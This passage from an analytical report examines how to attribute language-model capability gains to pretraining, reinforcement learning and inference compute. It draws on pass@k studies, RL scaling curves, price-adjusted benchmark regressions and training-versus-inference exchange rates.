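Both analyses also cover only one pair of models from one company, from when it first trained a model to reason at length. Ord suggested extending the work to other developers and to successive generations of reasoning models, where more RL could raise the whole curve, steepen it or allow longer answers. He expected outsiders to struggle to do this with public models, because their scores include gains from every other change and so inflate the apparent effect of RL. A developer could do it easily by running the version from just before the RL stage at several token budgets and publishing its scores next to those of the finished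 model.

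## Separating pretraining from post-training

To split the training gain between pretraining and RL, an analyst first finds out whether the new model uses a new base model. If the old and new models share a base, pretraining explains none of the gain. If they don't, the analyst needs the new base model's own score to see what post-training added.

### Open checkpoints

The best evidence is the base checkpoint, a copy of the model saved after pretraining. Alibaba publishes base versions of many of its Qwen models, which is why much RL research uses them. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints from every training stage of Olmo 3 (2025), which lets anyone measure what each stage added.

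Base models are awkward to test because they haven't learned to follow instructions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) found that base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical answers when the prompt contains no examples. Some of the apparent gain from RL therefore comes from learning to answer in the expected format.

Experiments that vary one stage and hold the others fixed can be more informative. Shen and colleagues trained chess models, which they have published, with 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. At a given RL compute, a model's pretraining loss (its error in predicting the next token) predicted its score after RL. The rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute grew, so RL did not erase the advantage of a better base model.

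Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and RL. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a narrower and usually better selection of text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested this stage on synthetic arithmetic problems with models of 100 million parameters. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. That gain counts as pretraining if the developer calls the checkpoint after mid-training the base model, and as post-training if the base model is the checkpoint before it. An analyst should therefore state which checkpoint the base model is.

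### Signs of a new base in closed models

Most leading developers release only the finished model, which leaves outsiders with indirect signs.

| Sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | Can settle the question if it is explicit | Phrases such as "upgraded version" fit a new base or more training on the old one |
| Later knowledge cutoff (the date of the newest events the model knows about) | Training on newer text | Further training can add recent text to an old base, and a new base can use old text |
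| New tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) | A new base, because a model learns its parameters for particular tokens | Several bases can share a tokenizer, and further training can adapt an old base to a new one |
| Different speed | A different number of active parameters | Chips, server load and software also change speed |
| Different price per token | A different size | Prices also reflect margins, competition and urgency |

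In May 2025, Redwood Research used token generation speed to compare the sizes of GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. GPT-4.5 was about half as fast, which would imply more than twice as many active parameters if all else were equal. All else is rarely equal, and GPT-5.5, for example, is available at different speeds and prices. Forecasters also can't use speed and price to detect a new base model that is the same size as the old one.

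A wrong guess about the base model leads forecasters to misattribute gains. Redwood Research thought o3 was probably built on GPT-4.1 and o1 on GPT-4o. Since GPT-4.1 was not much better than GPT-4o, Redwood credited most of o3's improvement to RL. If o3 was built on a stronger base, RL's share would be smaller. A new base is more likely when several signs appear together, such as a new tokenizer and a later training cutoff, but it is still possible when none of them appear.

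### The pass@k test

An analyst who has both the base and RL checkpoints can give each model many attempts at every problem. If the base model then solves as many problems as the RL model, RL mostly made existing abilities more reliable. If the RL model still solves more, RL may have extended the range of problems the model can solve.

Researchers usually draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones and estimate

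pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers out of 64, for example, pass@8 is 24%.

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each problem in 80% of a test set and no chance on the rest. RL raises the chance to 70% on 60% of the problems but lowers it to zero on all the others. With one attempt per problem, the RL model leads 42% to 8%. With 64 attempts, the base model leads 80% to 60%.

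The same curves show how much inference compute the RL saves. In this example, the base model needs about seven attempts to solve as many problems as the RL model solves in one, so someone who can check answers perfectly could skip the RL and use about seven times the inference compute.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in almost every comparison. They tested Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and other models on programming and problems that include images. The RL models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

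They then compared six RL algorithms by subtracting each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. The gap was 42.6 to 43.9 points for all six, so the trained models still could not reliably solve many of the problems that the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, instead raised pass@k at every k.

### Lucky guesses

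Lucky guesses become more likely as k grows, even on a test like AIME with 1,000 possible answers per question. Uniform random guessing would get a question right at least once 12% of the time in 128 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. Real models don't guess uniformly, but these rates are high enough that pass@1024 results on such a test need checking for lucky guesses.

Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL model for four of six. These samples are small. The same crossing appeared in programming, which is stronger evidence because a program almost never passes a full set of tests by luck.

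*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@k, which counts a correct answer only if a language model also approves the reasoning. But when *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) corrupted the reasoning in solutions, the judge models approved them almost as often as before. CoT-Pass@k therefore can't yet replace having humans read the reasoning or using tasks where guessing the answer is nearly impossible.

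### Longer RL runs

Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would eventually make a model surpass its base model. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that it does. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported solution strategies that the base model lacked.

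*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) tested a later version, ProRL v2, along with 19 other released RL models of up to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every problem eight times under a token limit. Yang split the change in pass@1 into finishing (how often a model answers before it runs out of tokens), reliability (how often a finished answer is right) and reach. Reach covers problems that the RL model solves and the base model gets wrong in all eight finished attempts, minus the reverse. This is a stricter test than McFadyen and colleagues' measure of the same name.

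Leaving reach aside, the first two parts are

finishing gain = change in share finished × accuracy of the RL model's finished answers

reliability gain = share the base model finishes × change in accuracy of finished answers

If a base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, it scores 30%. An RL model that finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right scores 49.5%. Of the 19.5-point gain, 16.5 points then come from finishing more answers and 3 from getting more of the finished answers right.

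At the token limit used in its training, ProRL v2's whole gain on physics problems came from finishing answers within the limit. Larger budgets often removed such gains. On the problems where finishing helped RL models at a 4,000-token limit, those models scored 68% and their base models 44% at that limit, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. Comparing a model before and after RL at a tight limit can therefore make RL appear to add abilities that the base model would show with more inference compute.

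Among the sixteen models whose bases rarely ran out of tokens, reliability on physics rose by an average of 3.2 points and finishing by 0.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of the four test sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, by sampling more answers or reading the solutions, and about five still counted as solved only by an RL model.

These results weaken the claim that much of a released RL model's score comes from new abilities. They don't refute *ProRL* in general, because Yang tested only physics and mathematics, and the twenty starting models had already learned from stronger models' reasoning.

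### When RL extends what a model can solve

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the results conflict. In mathematics, RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, the same pattern that Yue and colleagues found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics problems raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming benchmark.

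The clearest controlled evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who knew exactly what their models had seen in pretraining. They pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then ran RL at different levels of difficulty. On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they ran RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. A solution counted only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain.

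RL can't easily reinforce a solution the model never produces. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time, and the other groups provide nothing to learn from. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that small models could perform every step of a task reliably and still gain nothing from RL because they never put the steps together. After a modest number of complete worked examples, RL produced large gains.

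The effect of RL also depends on the training that comes before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to unfinished base models and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. RL after fine-tuning on worked solutions mainly raised pass@1, possibly because the fine-tuning had already shown the model how to solve those problems.

Agents may have more room to improve, since their later steps depend on what they found earlier. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool and 64 attempts per question. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the first, the RL model solved 81 and the base model 77. RL gained five questions that the base model had missed and lost one that it had solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. When questions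 that needed two independent searches are included, RL gained ten and lost two, which is better evidence of a real but small effect.

A clear rise in pass@k does not prove that RL gave the model a new ability. If RL raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 per attempt, pass@1024 for that problem rises from about 10% to almost 100%, even though the base model could already solve it. Whether the ability is new hardly matters for most forecasts, because no user will pay for 10,000 attempts at each task.

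The 2026 work rules out the general claims that RL only sharpens what the base model can already do and that more RL always extends it. RL mainly improves reliability on tasks the base model can already do, and it adds new abilities most clearly on tasks just beyond those. The experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how much new ability comes from the far larger RL runs at leading developers. The large gains in reach that McFadyen and colleagues measured between model generations don't show this either, since new base models could explain them.

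### How gains grow with RL compute

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the returns to RL with the returns to inference, using the two charts that OpenAI published for o1. Accuracy on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute. A later OpenAI chart shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, from early o1 training to o3.

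| Chart | Gain per tenfold increase (points) | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 30 | 100 times |
| o1, RL | 16.5 | about 4,300 times |
| o1 to o3, RL | 15.5 | about 7,400 times |

Ord rounds the last two figures to 10,000 and concludes that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain. By this rule, ten times more RL compute improves performance about as much as three times more tokens. The curves for o1 and o3 at different token budgets fit the rule, since o3 needed roughly a third as many tokens for the same score. Ord found the same threefold reduction in tokens between o3 and GPT-5, but this supports the rule only if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

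*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* provides a controlled test of the RL half of the comparison. It trained models on mathematics problems and fitted this curve to their accuracy R at RL compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting accuracy, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. For ScaleRL, the recipe the paper recommends, B was about 2, so going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes about four times as much compute (a factor of 16^(1/B)). At ten times C_mid, the model has made 99% of its possible gain.

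This is very different from a steady rise over four orders of magnitude. Part of the difference comes from the range of compute, because the fits exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress is less predictable, and the longest run used 100,000. ScaleRL also levelled off at 61% on held-out problems, so no amount of compute would have taken that model to 80%. Changes to the model or training can raise this ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and longer answers during training also raised it. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

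The straight line in OpenAI's chart could therefore come from a series of S-shaped curves, with each improvement in method or data raising the ceiling before the previous curve flattened. If so, Ord's slope reflects the combined effect of more compute and these improvements, and compute alone would have achieved less. The slope also depends on the base model. Shen and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes RL gains steeper.

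Ord's ratio of 10,000 to 100 is a reasonable summary of two OpenAI models on one competition, but these experiments give no reason to treat it as a constant. None of them measured RL and inference scaling side by side on the same models, so they don't test the ratio itself. His estimate that matching a jump such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute is weaker still, because it multiplies this ratio by another uncertain one.

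Extrapolation has worked over short distances. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest ScaleRL run closely predicted the next 50,000. Cheng and colleagues extended two runs to nearly twice the compute used for fitting. The model trained only on mathematics stayed close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, while the one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off. The two kinds of curve had looked almost identical over the fitted range, so no one could tell from the early data which run was approaching a ceiling.

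### RL's share of training compute

If RL uses s times as much compute as pretraining and a developer multiplies it by m, total training compute grows by

(1 + m × s) / (1 + s)

With s at 1%, ten times more RL raises the total by 9%. With s at 100%, the total grows 5.5-fold.

| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate from training steps |
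| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% | Reported GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Reported GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% | Epoch AI's estimate from generated tokens |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 100% | Ord's reading of xAI's launch chart |

The two DeepSeek figures, 20% and 3.75%, are hard to reconcile. R1-Zero, the version trained with RL directly from the base model, took 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At the 30% utilization that Epoch AI assumes for a similar run, that is about 10^23 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 is 6 × 10^23, which the chips could not perform in that time even at their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. R1's training differed from R1-Zero's, but it would have needed about six times as much RL to justify the 20% figure, which is therefore probably too high. With a share of 3.75%, ten times as much RL would have raised DeepSeek's total compute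 by a third instead of multiplying it by 2.5.

Epoch AI predicted in May 2025 that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. In July, xAI showed a chart at the launch of Grok 4 in which RL appeared to use as much compute as pretraining, so the first part of the forecast seems to have come true at xAI within two months. In November, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. Developers keep these figures confidential, so the forecast is still unconfirmed for the other companies, and so is the slowdown that Epoch AI expected to follow.

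If xAI's chart counts GPU time, RL may have used fewer operations than pretraining despite its equal share, because generating text uses chips less efficiently. In Xiaomi's run, training on the model's attempts took 44% of RL's GPU time. If that step was as efficient as pretraining, an RL stage with the same GPU time as pretraining would perform about 60% as many operations.

The chess experiments suggest that RL's best share of training compute rises with the total budget. Shen and colleagues calculated that, to maximize pass@1, RL should take about 20% of all training compute for a model of 50 million parameters and 28% for one of 680 million. These shares equal 25% and 39% of pretraining compute, the measure used in the table. For pass@16, larger models gained almost nothing from RL, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute.

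### Where the stages overlap

Much of RL consists of inference, and some of the attempts a model generates provide no training signal. DeepSeek's method compares answers within a group, so under its simple rule, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong is useless for training. If the developer discards half of the groups for this reason, generation's share of the operations rises from the usual 25% to 40%.

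Longer tasks need still more generation for each result. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord calculates how much information a model receives from a task it can only pass or fail. If the chance of success is p, a result provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail result provides at most 1 bit of information when the chance of success is 50%, and 0.29 bits when it is 95%. Ord estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token, so a 10,000-token attempt yields at most 1 bit, while pretraining on the same number of tokens would yield about 30,000. These figures are upper limits and ignore how useful each bit is. A result on a relevant task may teach a model more than the exact wording of a forum comment. Still, the comparison explains why cheaper inference also makes RL cheaper, and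 why RL on long agent tasks can use so much compute.

The stages also overlap because developers train models on reasoning that other models produced. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was trained on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini before its own tiny RL stage, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra was trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Their low RL shares therefore leave out the RL used to train o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Generating such data can take little compute. A million examples of 10,000 tokens each, written by a model with 100 billion active parameters, take about 2 × 10^21 operations, or 0.02% of the pretraining run in the first section's example.

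A developer can add reasoning examples at almost any stage of training. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) used one collection of about 800,000 examples as a separate mid-training stage, mixed into pretraining, or mixed into RL. The same data would count towards a different stage in each case, which is also a problem for laws that define training compute.

Suppose an old base model scores 20 and RL raises it to 50. The developer adds the RL model's best reasoning to the next pretraining run, and the new base scores 45 before RL and 60 after it. In a comparison of checkpoints, the new pretraining appears to add 25 points and the new RL 15. But if the new base would have scored only 28 without the added reasoning, 17 of those 25 points depend on the earlier RL. Only the developer could measure this, by repeating the pretraining without that data.

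## Estimating the shares from public data on many models

Outsiders can't repeat a training run, but they can compare the published scores, prices and training compute of many models. They can use these data to estimate how fast scores rise when inference spending stays fixed, and how much extra inference makes up for less training. The estimates describe patterns among models that developers chose to release, so they are weaker evidence about causes than a controlled run.

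### Holding price fixed

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, took scores and token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark database, and prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares models. They calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark by multiplying its token count by the lowest price any provider charged. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. The dataset has 138 price points from 93 models for GPQA Diamond, but only 21 from 19 models for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems.

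They then fitted two equations, in which s is the score and t is time in years:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α + β·t + error

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α′ + β′·t + γ·log₁₀(price) + error

The left side is the score in log-odds. β is the yearly improvement, and β′ is the yearly improvement among models that cost the same to run. If newer models score higher partly because they cost more to run, β′ will be smaller than β. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm for price, but its price trends fit base 10.

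The main sample excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. In this sample, the GPQA Diamond trend falls from 1.30 to 0.68 log-odds per year after controlling for price. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. Rising prices are therefore associated with about 48% of the trend.

| Benchmark and sample | Data points | Yearly trend | Yearly trend at fixed price | Price coefficient γ |
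|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, main sample | 53 | 1.30 ± 0.22 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Mock AIME, main sample | 42 | 2.6 ± 0.6 | 2.2 ± 0.2 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, main sample | 13 | 1.1 ± 0.6 | 0.89 ± 0.33 | 0.73 |
| GPQA Diamond, record-setters | 7 | 1.00 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Mock AIME, record-setters | 5 | 2.5 ± 0.5 | 3.3 ± 0.8 | −1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, record-setters | 5 | 1.00 ± 0.20 | 0.77 ± 0.14 | 0.30 |

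The ranges are standard errors. On the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the fall in the main sample is smaller than the standard error of the original trend. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Gundlach and colleagues enter a model again, with the same score, each time its price changes.

Controlling for price changes nothing among the seven models that set a GPQA Diamond record, but inference spending may still have contributed to the records. A record-setter has to beat every earlier model, so score and date must rise together in this sample. Date alone explains 97% of the variation, which leaves almost nothing for price to explain. The samples of five provide even weaker evidence. Taken literally, the mock AIME coefficient of −1.5 means that spending ten times as much lowers the score. The coefficient is probably negative because the equation fits three coefficients to five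 points.

Gundlach and colleagues also report that the frontier trend on GPQA Diamond is 48% higher than the cost-adjusted trend. This figure, which is different from the earlier 48%, compares the trend of 1.00 for record-setting models with the trend of 0.68 for the main sample. The two trends differ both in which models they include and in whether they control for price.

### Why the fall is smaller on AIME

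In least-squares regression, the two trends have an exact relationship:

β − β′ = γ × yearly rise in log₁₀(price)

On GPQA Diamond, the gap of 0.62 and the coefficient of 0.57 imply that prices in the sample rose by 1.09 orders of magnitude a year, or about 12-fold. On the mock AIME, the gap of 0.4 and the coefficient of 1.5 imply a rise of about 1.8-fold a year, and on SWE-bench Verified the rise is about 1.9-fold.

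A tenfold increase in spending is therefore associated with a much larger gain on the mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. Controlling for spending removes less of the AIME trend because spending grew more slowly in that sample. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that AIME and SWE-bench Verified benefited from RL that didn't directly raise inference costs. That may partly explain the small fall in the AIME trend, but the small fall is not evidence that inference matters little on AIME.

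The same calculation explains the apparent conflict with Ord's estimate that longer reasoning accounts for 92% of the gain on this mock exam. His estimate covers one pair of models, while the regression averages over dozens of data points whose prices less than doubled each year.

### Price as a stand-in for compute

Inference compute can grow even at a fixed price, because hardware gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls by 30% a year, so the same money buys about 1.4 times as much computation a year later. With a coefficient of 0.57, this growth adds 0.09 log-odds a year to the GPQA Diamond trend at fixed price. At fixed computation, the trend would be about 0.59 instead of 0.68, and inference would be associated with 55% of the total.

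Another bias works in the opposite direction. A model can cost more because it reasons for longer or because it is larger, and a larger model has usually had more pretraining too. Two invented models, released on the same day and each run at two effort settings, illustrate the problem.

| Model and effort | Cost of the benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small, low | $1 | 40 |
| Small, high | $10 | 50 |
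| Large, low | $10 | 60 |
| Large, high | $100 | 70 |

For both models, more effort adds 10 points per tenfold increase in cost. A regression on the four rows gives 15 points, because the large model is both better and more expensive. An analyst who took that coefficient as the effect of longer reasoning would overstate the effect by half.

Release dates cause a similar problem. New models tend to come with more pretraining, more RL and longer reasoning together, but the equation contains only date and price. If the more expensive models at a given date also have more RL, the price coefficient includes some of RL's effect. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove this bias, because it wouldn't include the amount of RL.

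### Cheaper at a fixed score, dearer at the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues also make price the dependent variable, to measure how the cost of achieving a given score changes over time. In the main sample, that cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on the mock AIME and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. They summarize this as 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. The 90% interval for SWE-bench Verified runs from a rise of about 50% to a 32-fold fall, so the result on that benchmark alone doesn't establish a decline.

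The cost of running the record-setting model rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period. Both trends can hold at once. Suppose a record score costs $100 to reach. If the cost of reaching a given score falls fivefold in a year and the cost of setting a record triples, then a year later the old record score costs $20 and the new one costs $300, which is 15 times as much.

METR (2026), in a note on capability metrics, explains that a single efficiency figure would describe the whole improvement if each new generation needed the same fraction of its predecessor's spending at every score. There is some reason to think that new models instead improve most at high spending, where they reach scores that their predecessors could hardly have reached at any price. Measuring how much the cost of an old score has fallen misses that improvement.

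The rate of decline also depends on the score. In the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores that Gundlach and colleagues examined, the price fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at models with downloadable weights, which sell closer to cost because many companies can serve them. After they also removed the effect of falling hardware prices, the price still fell about threefold a year.

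Estimates from other public data vary much more. Epoch AI's estimate that prices fall 9- to 900-fold a year is based on the price per token, so it doesn't account for the growing number of tokens in each answer. In a later newsletter, Epoch AI put the fall at very roughly 5- to 10-fold and warned that part of it may be an artefact. Small models that learn from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score can fall faster than the price of useful work.

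In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) calculated how fast the cost of running a whole index of benchmarks fell at each score level. The median fall was 73-fold a year. An average weighted toward the more precise estimates was 32,000-fold, but leaving out one score level, which the very expensive o1 distorted, reduced it to 27-fold. The median is safer than this average, which is a poor basis for a forecast because one model can change it a thousandfold.

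Tadepalli (2026) needed a yearly rate of efficiency progress for the model of automated AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He combined four estimates, equivalent to gains of 3.2-fold, 2.7-fold, 2.5-fold and 1.1-fold a year. He gave half the weight to the highest, the GPQA Diamond figure from Gundlach and colleagues, because it is the only one about inference, although he criticized it for relying on a small set of open models over a short period. In his simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could become self-accelerating.

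### The exchange rate between training and inference

If two models reach the same score, one with more training and the other with more inference, the difference gives an exchange rate:

exchange rate = orders of magnitude of inference added / orders of magnitude of training saved

A rate of 1 means that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times as much inference compute to perform equally well. The rate measures how one kind of compute can replace the other at equal performance, not how much each contributed to a particular jump in performance.

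Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this with about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns a game by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. They played Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. On a 9 × 9 board, a program trained with ten times the compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play, an exchange rate of 1.18. The trade stopped once the search had shrunk to a single position and could not be reduced further.

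Jones had expected that replacing search with training would take much more compute. He explained the result by saying that search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

Villalobos and Atkinson extended the idea to other systems in 2023. They estimated how far each technique can trade training compute against inference compute. Epoch AI reproduces their estimates, which are given here as factors.

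| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times | 5 times |
| Searching ahead in games | 40 times | 40 times |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times |

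The implied exchange rates range from about 0.6 for the smaller model to 2 for repeated attempts when checking answers takes little compute. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb was that a technique saves about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute but increases the other by somewhat more than one order of magnitude. They couldn't give a figure for chain of thought, which has since become the main way to use inference compute.

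The exchange rate also affects how a developer should divide its compute. Suppose saving β orders of magnitude of training compute T costs α orders of magnitude of total inference compute I over the model's lifetime. Moving a small distance x along the curve of equal performance changes the total to

10^(−βx) × T + 10^(αx) × I

For the original split (x = 0) to minimize this total, αI must equal βT. Training then takes a share α/(α + β) of all compute, which is half at an exchange rate of 1 and two-thirds at a rate of 2. Epoch AI concluded that training and inference should use broadly similar amounts of compute unless the exchange rate is very far from 1 or no further trades are available.

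### An estimate from reasoning models

Ruiloba Portilla estimated the exchange rate for recent language models by combining scores and output tokens from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He sorted the runs into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and into eight bands of token use. He averaged the ten highest scores in each combination of bands, then read off how many tokens each training-compute band needed to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond.

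Models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. The post describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the arithmetic gives less:

1,600,000 / 111,300 = 14.4, and log₁₀ 14.4 = 1.16

A gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25. Both values fall within the range of 1 to 2 that Ruiloba Portilla cites from Villalobos and Atkinson, so his comparison with their work still holds. The error grows with extrapolation. Replacing three orders of magnitude of training would take about 3,000 times more tokens at the corrected rate and 16,000 times at the published one.

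The width of the bands creates more uncertainty than the arithmetic does. If the middles of the two bands are one order of magnitude apart, the models that determine the result could be 0.5 to 1.5 orders apart. The exchange rate could then range from 0.8 to 2.3, even if every estimate of training compute were exact.

Tokens also differ from operations, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. Under the usual rule for dividing training compute between model size and data, a model trained with ten times more compute has about 3.2 times more parameters. Each token from the smaller model would then take about a third as many operations, so 14.4 times more tokens would take only 4.6 times more operations. The exchange rate would be 0.66 in operations instead of 1.16 in tokens. Many developers now train smaller models on more data than the rule recommends, so the true correction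 varies between models. The close match between 14.4 and Jones's 15 is probably a coincidence, since Jones measured compute and Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens.

Ruiloba Portilla also plotted training compute against tokens and coloured each combination by its average score. Combinations with similar scores form rough L shapes. Along each arm of an L, adding more of one input no longer makes up for having less of the other, so an exchange rate applies only near the corner, where both still help. For example, on a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 operations needed ten times more tokens than those trained with 10^24 to 10^25 to reach the same score. That result doesn't show whether the smaller models could match one trained with 10^26.

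### Two models released together

Comparing models released on the same day by the same developer removes some of the confounding. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together, and Epoch AI estimates that the larger model used nine times more training compute. The larger model has 5.1 billion active parameters and the smaller has 3.6 billion, so the larger needs only about 1.4 times as many operations per token.

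Ruiloba Portilla compared the two models at low and high effort, which is the four-cell design with model size in place of RL. The larger model scored higher throughout, but the benefit of extra tokens varied greatly by benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one per tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. The smaller model tended to gain at least as much as the larger one on the easier benchmarks.

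A ratio of two slopes is unstable because it becomes very large whenever the smaller model gains almost nothing. Each slope here is also based on only two effort settings. The broad pattern is still plausible because it matches Snell and colleagues' finding that extra inference compute helps little on the hardest problems.

The post's results count against its conclusion that inference replaces training most effectively on harder and longer tasks. If a small model gains little from extra tokens on hard tasks, tokens are a poor replacement for the training it lacks. The exchange rate should therefore be higher on hard tasks, or not exist.

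### How much training compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how far training compute explains the differences between models. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Their equation is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = β₀ + β_c·log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + error

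The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field, the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantages, and the error term captures whatever is particular to one model. Ten times more training compute was associated with a gain of 0.79 in log-odds, and a model from the last period did as well as a first-period model trained with 7.5 times more compute.

Across all 809 models, training compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% is particular to individual models. Much of that 47% could come from post-training. 770 models descend from 211 base models, and most developers don't report the size of their fine-tuning data. Many models therefore share a base and have the same or nearly the same recorded compute, but their scores differ. The equation can assign those differences only to the developer, the period or the individual model.

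Among the best models, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to training compute. This figure describes the leading model in each period, while the earlier one describes the spread among hundreds of models. The leading models differ enormously in training compute, so it explains most of the difference in their performance. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds.

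| Component | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |

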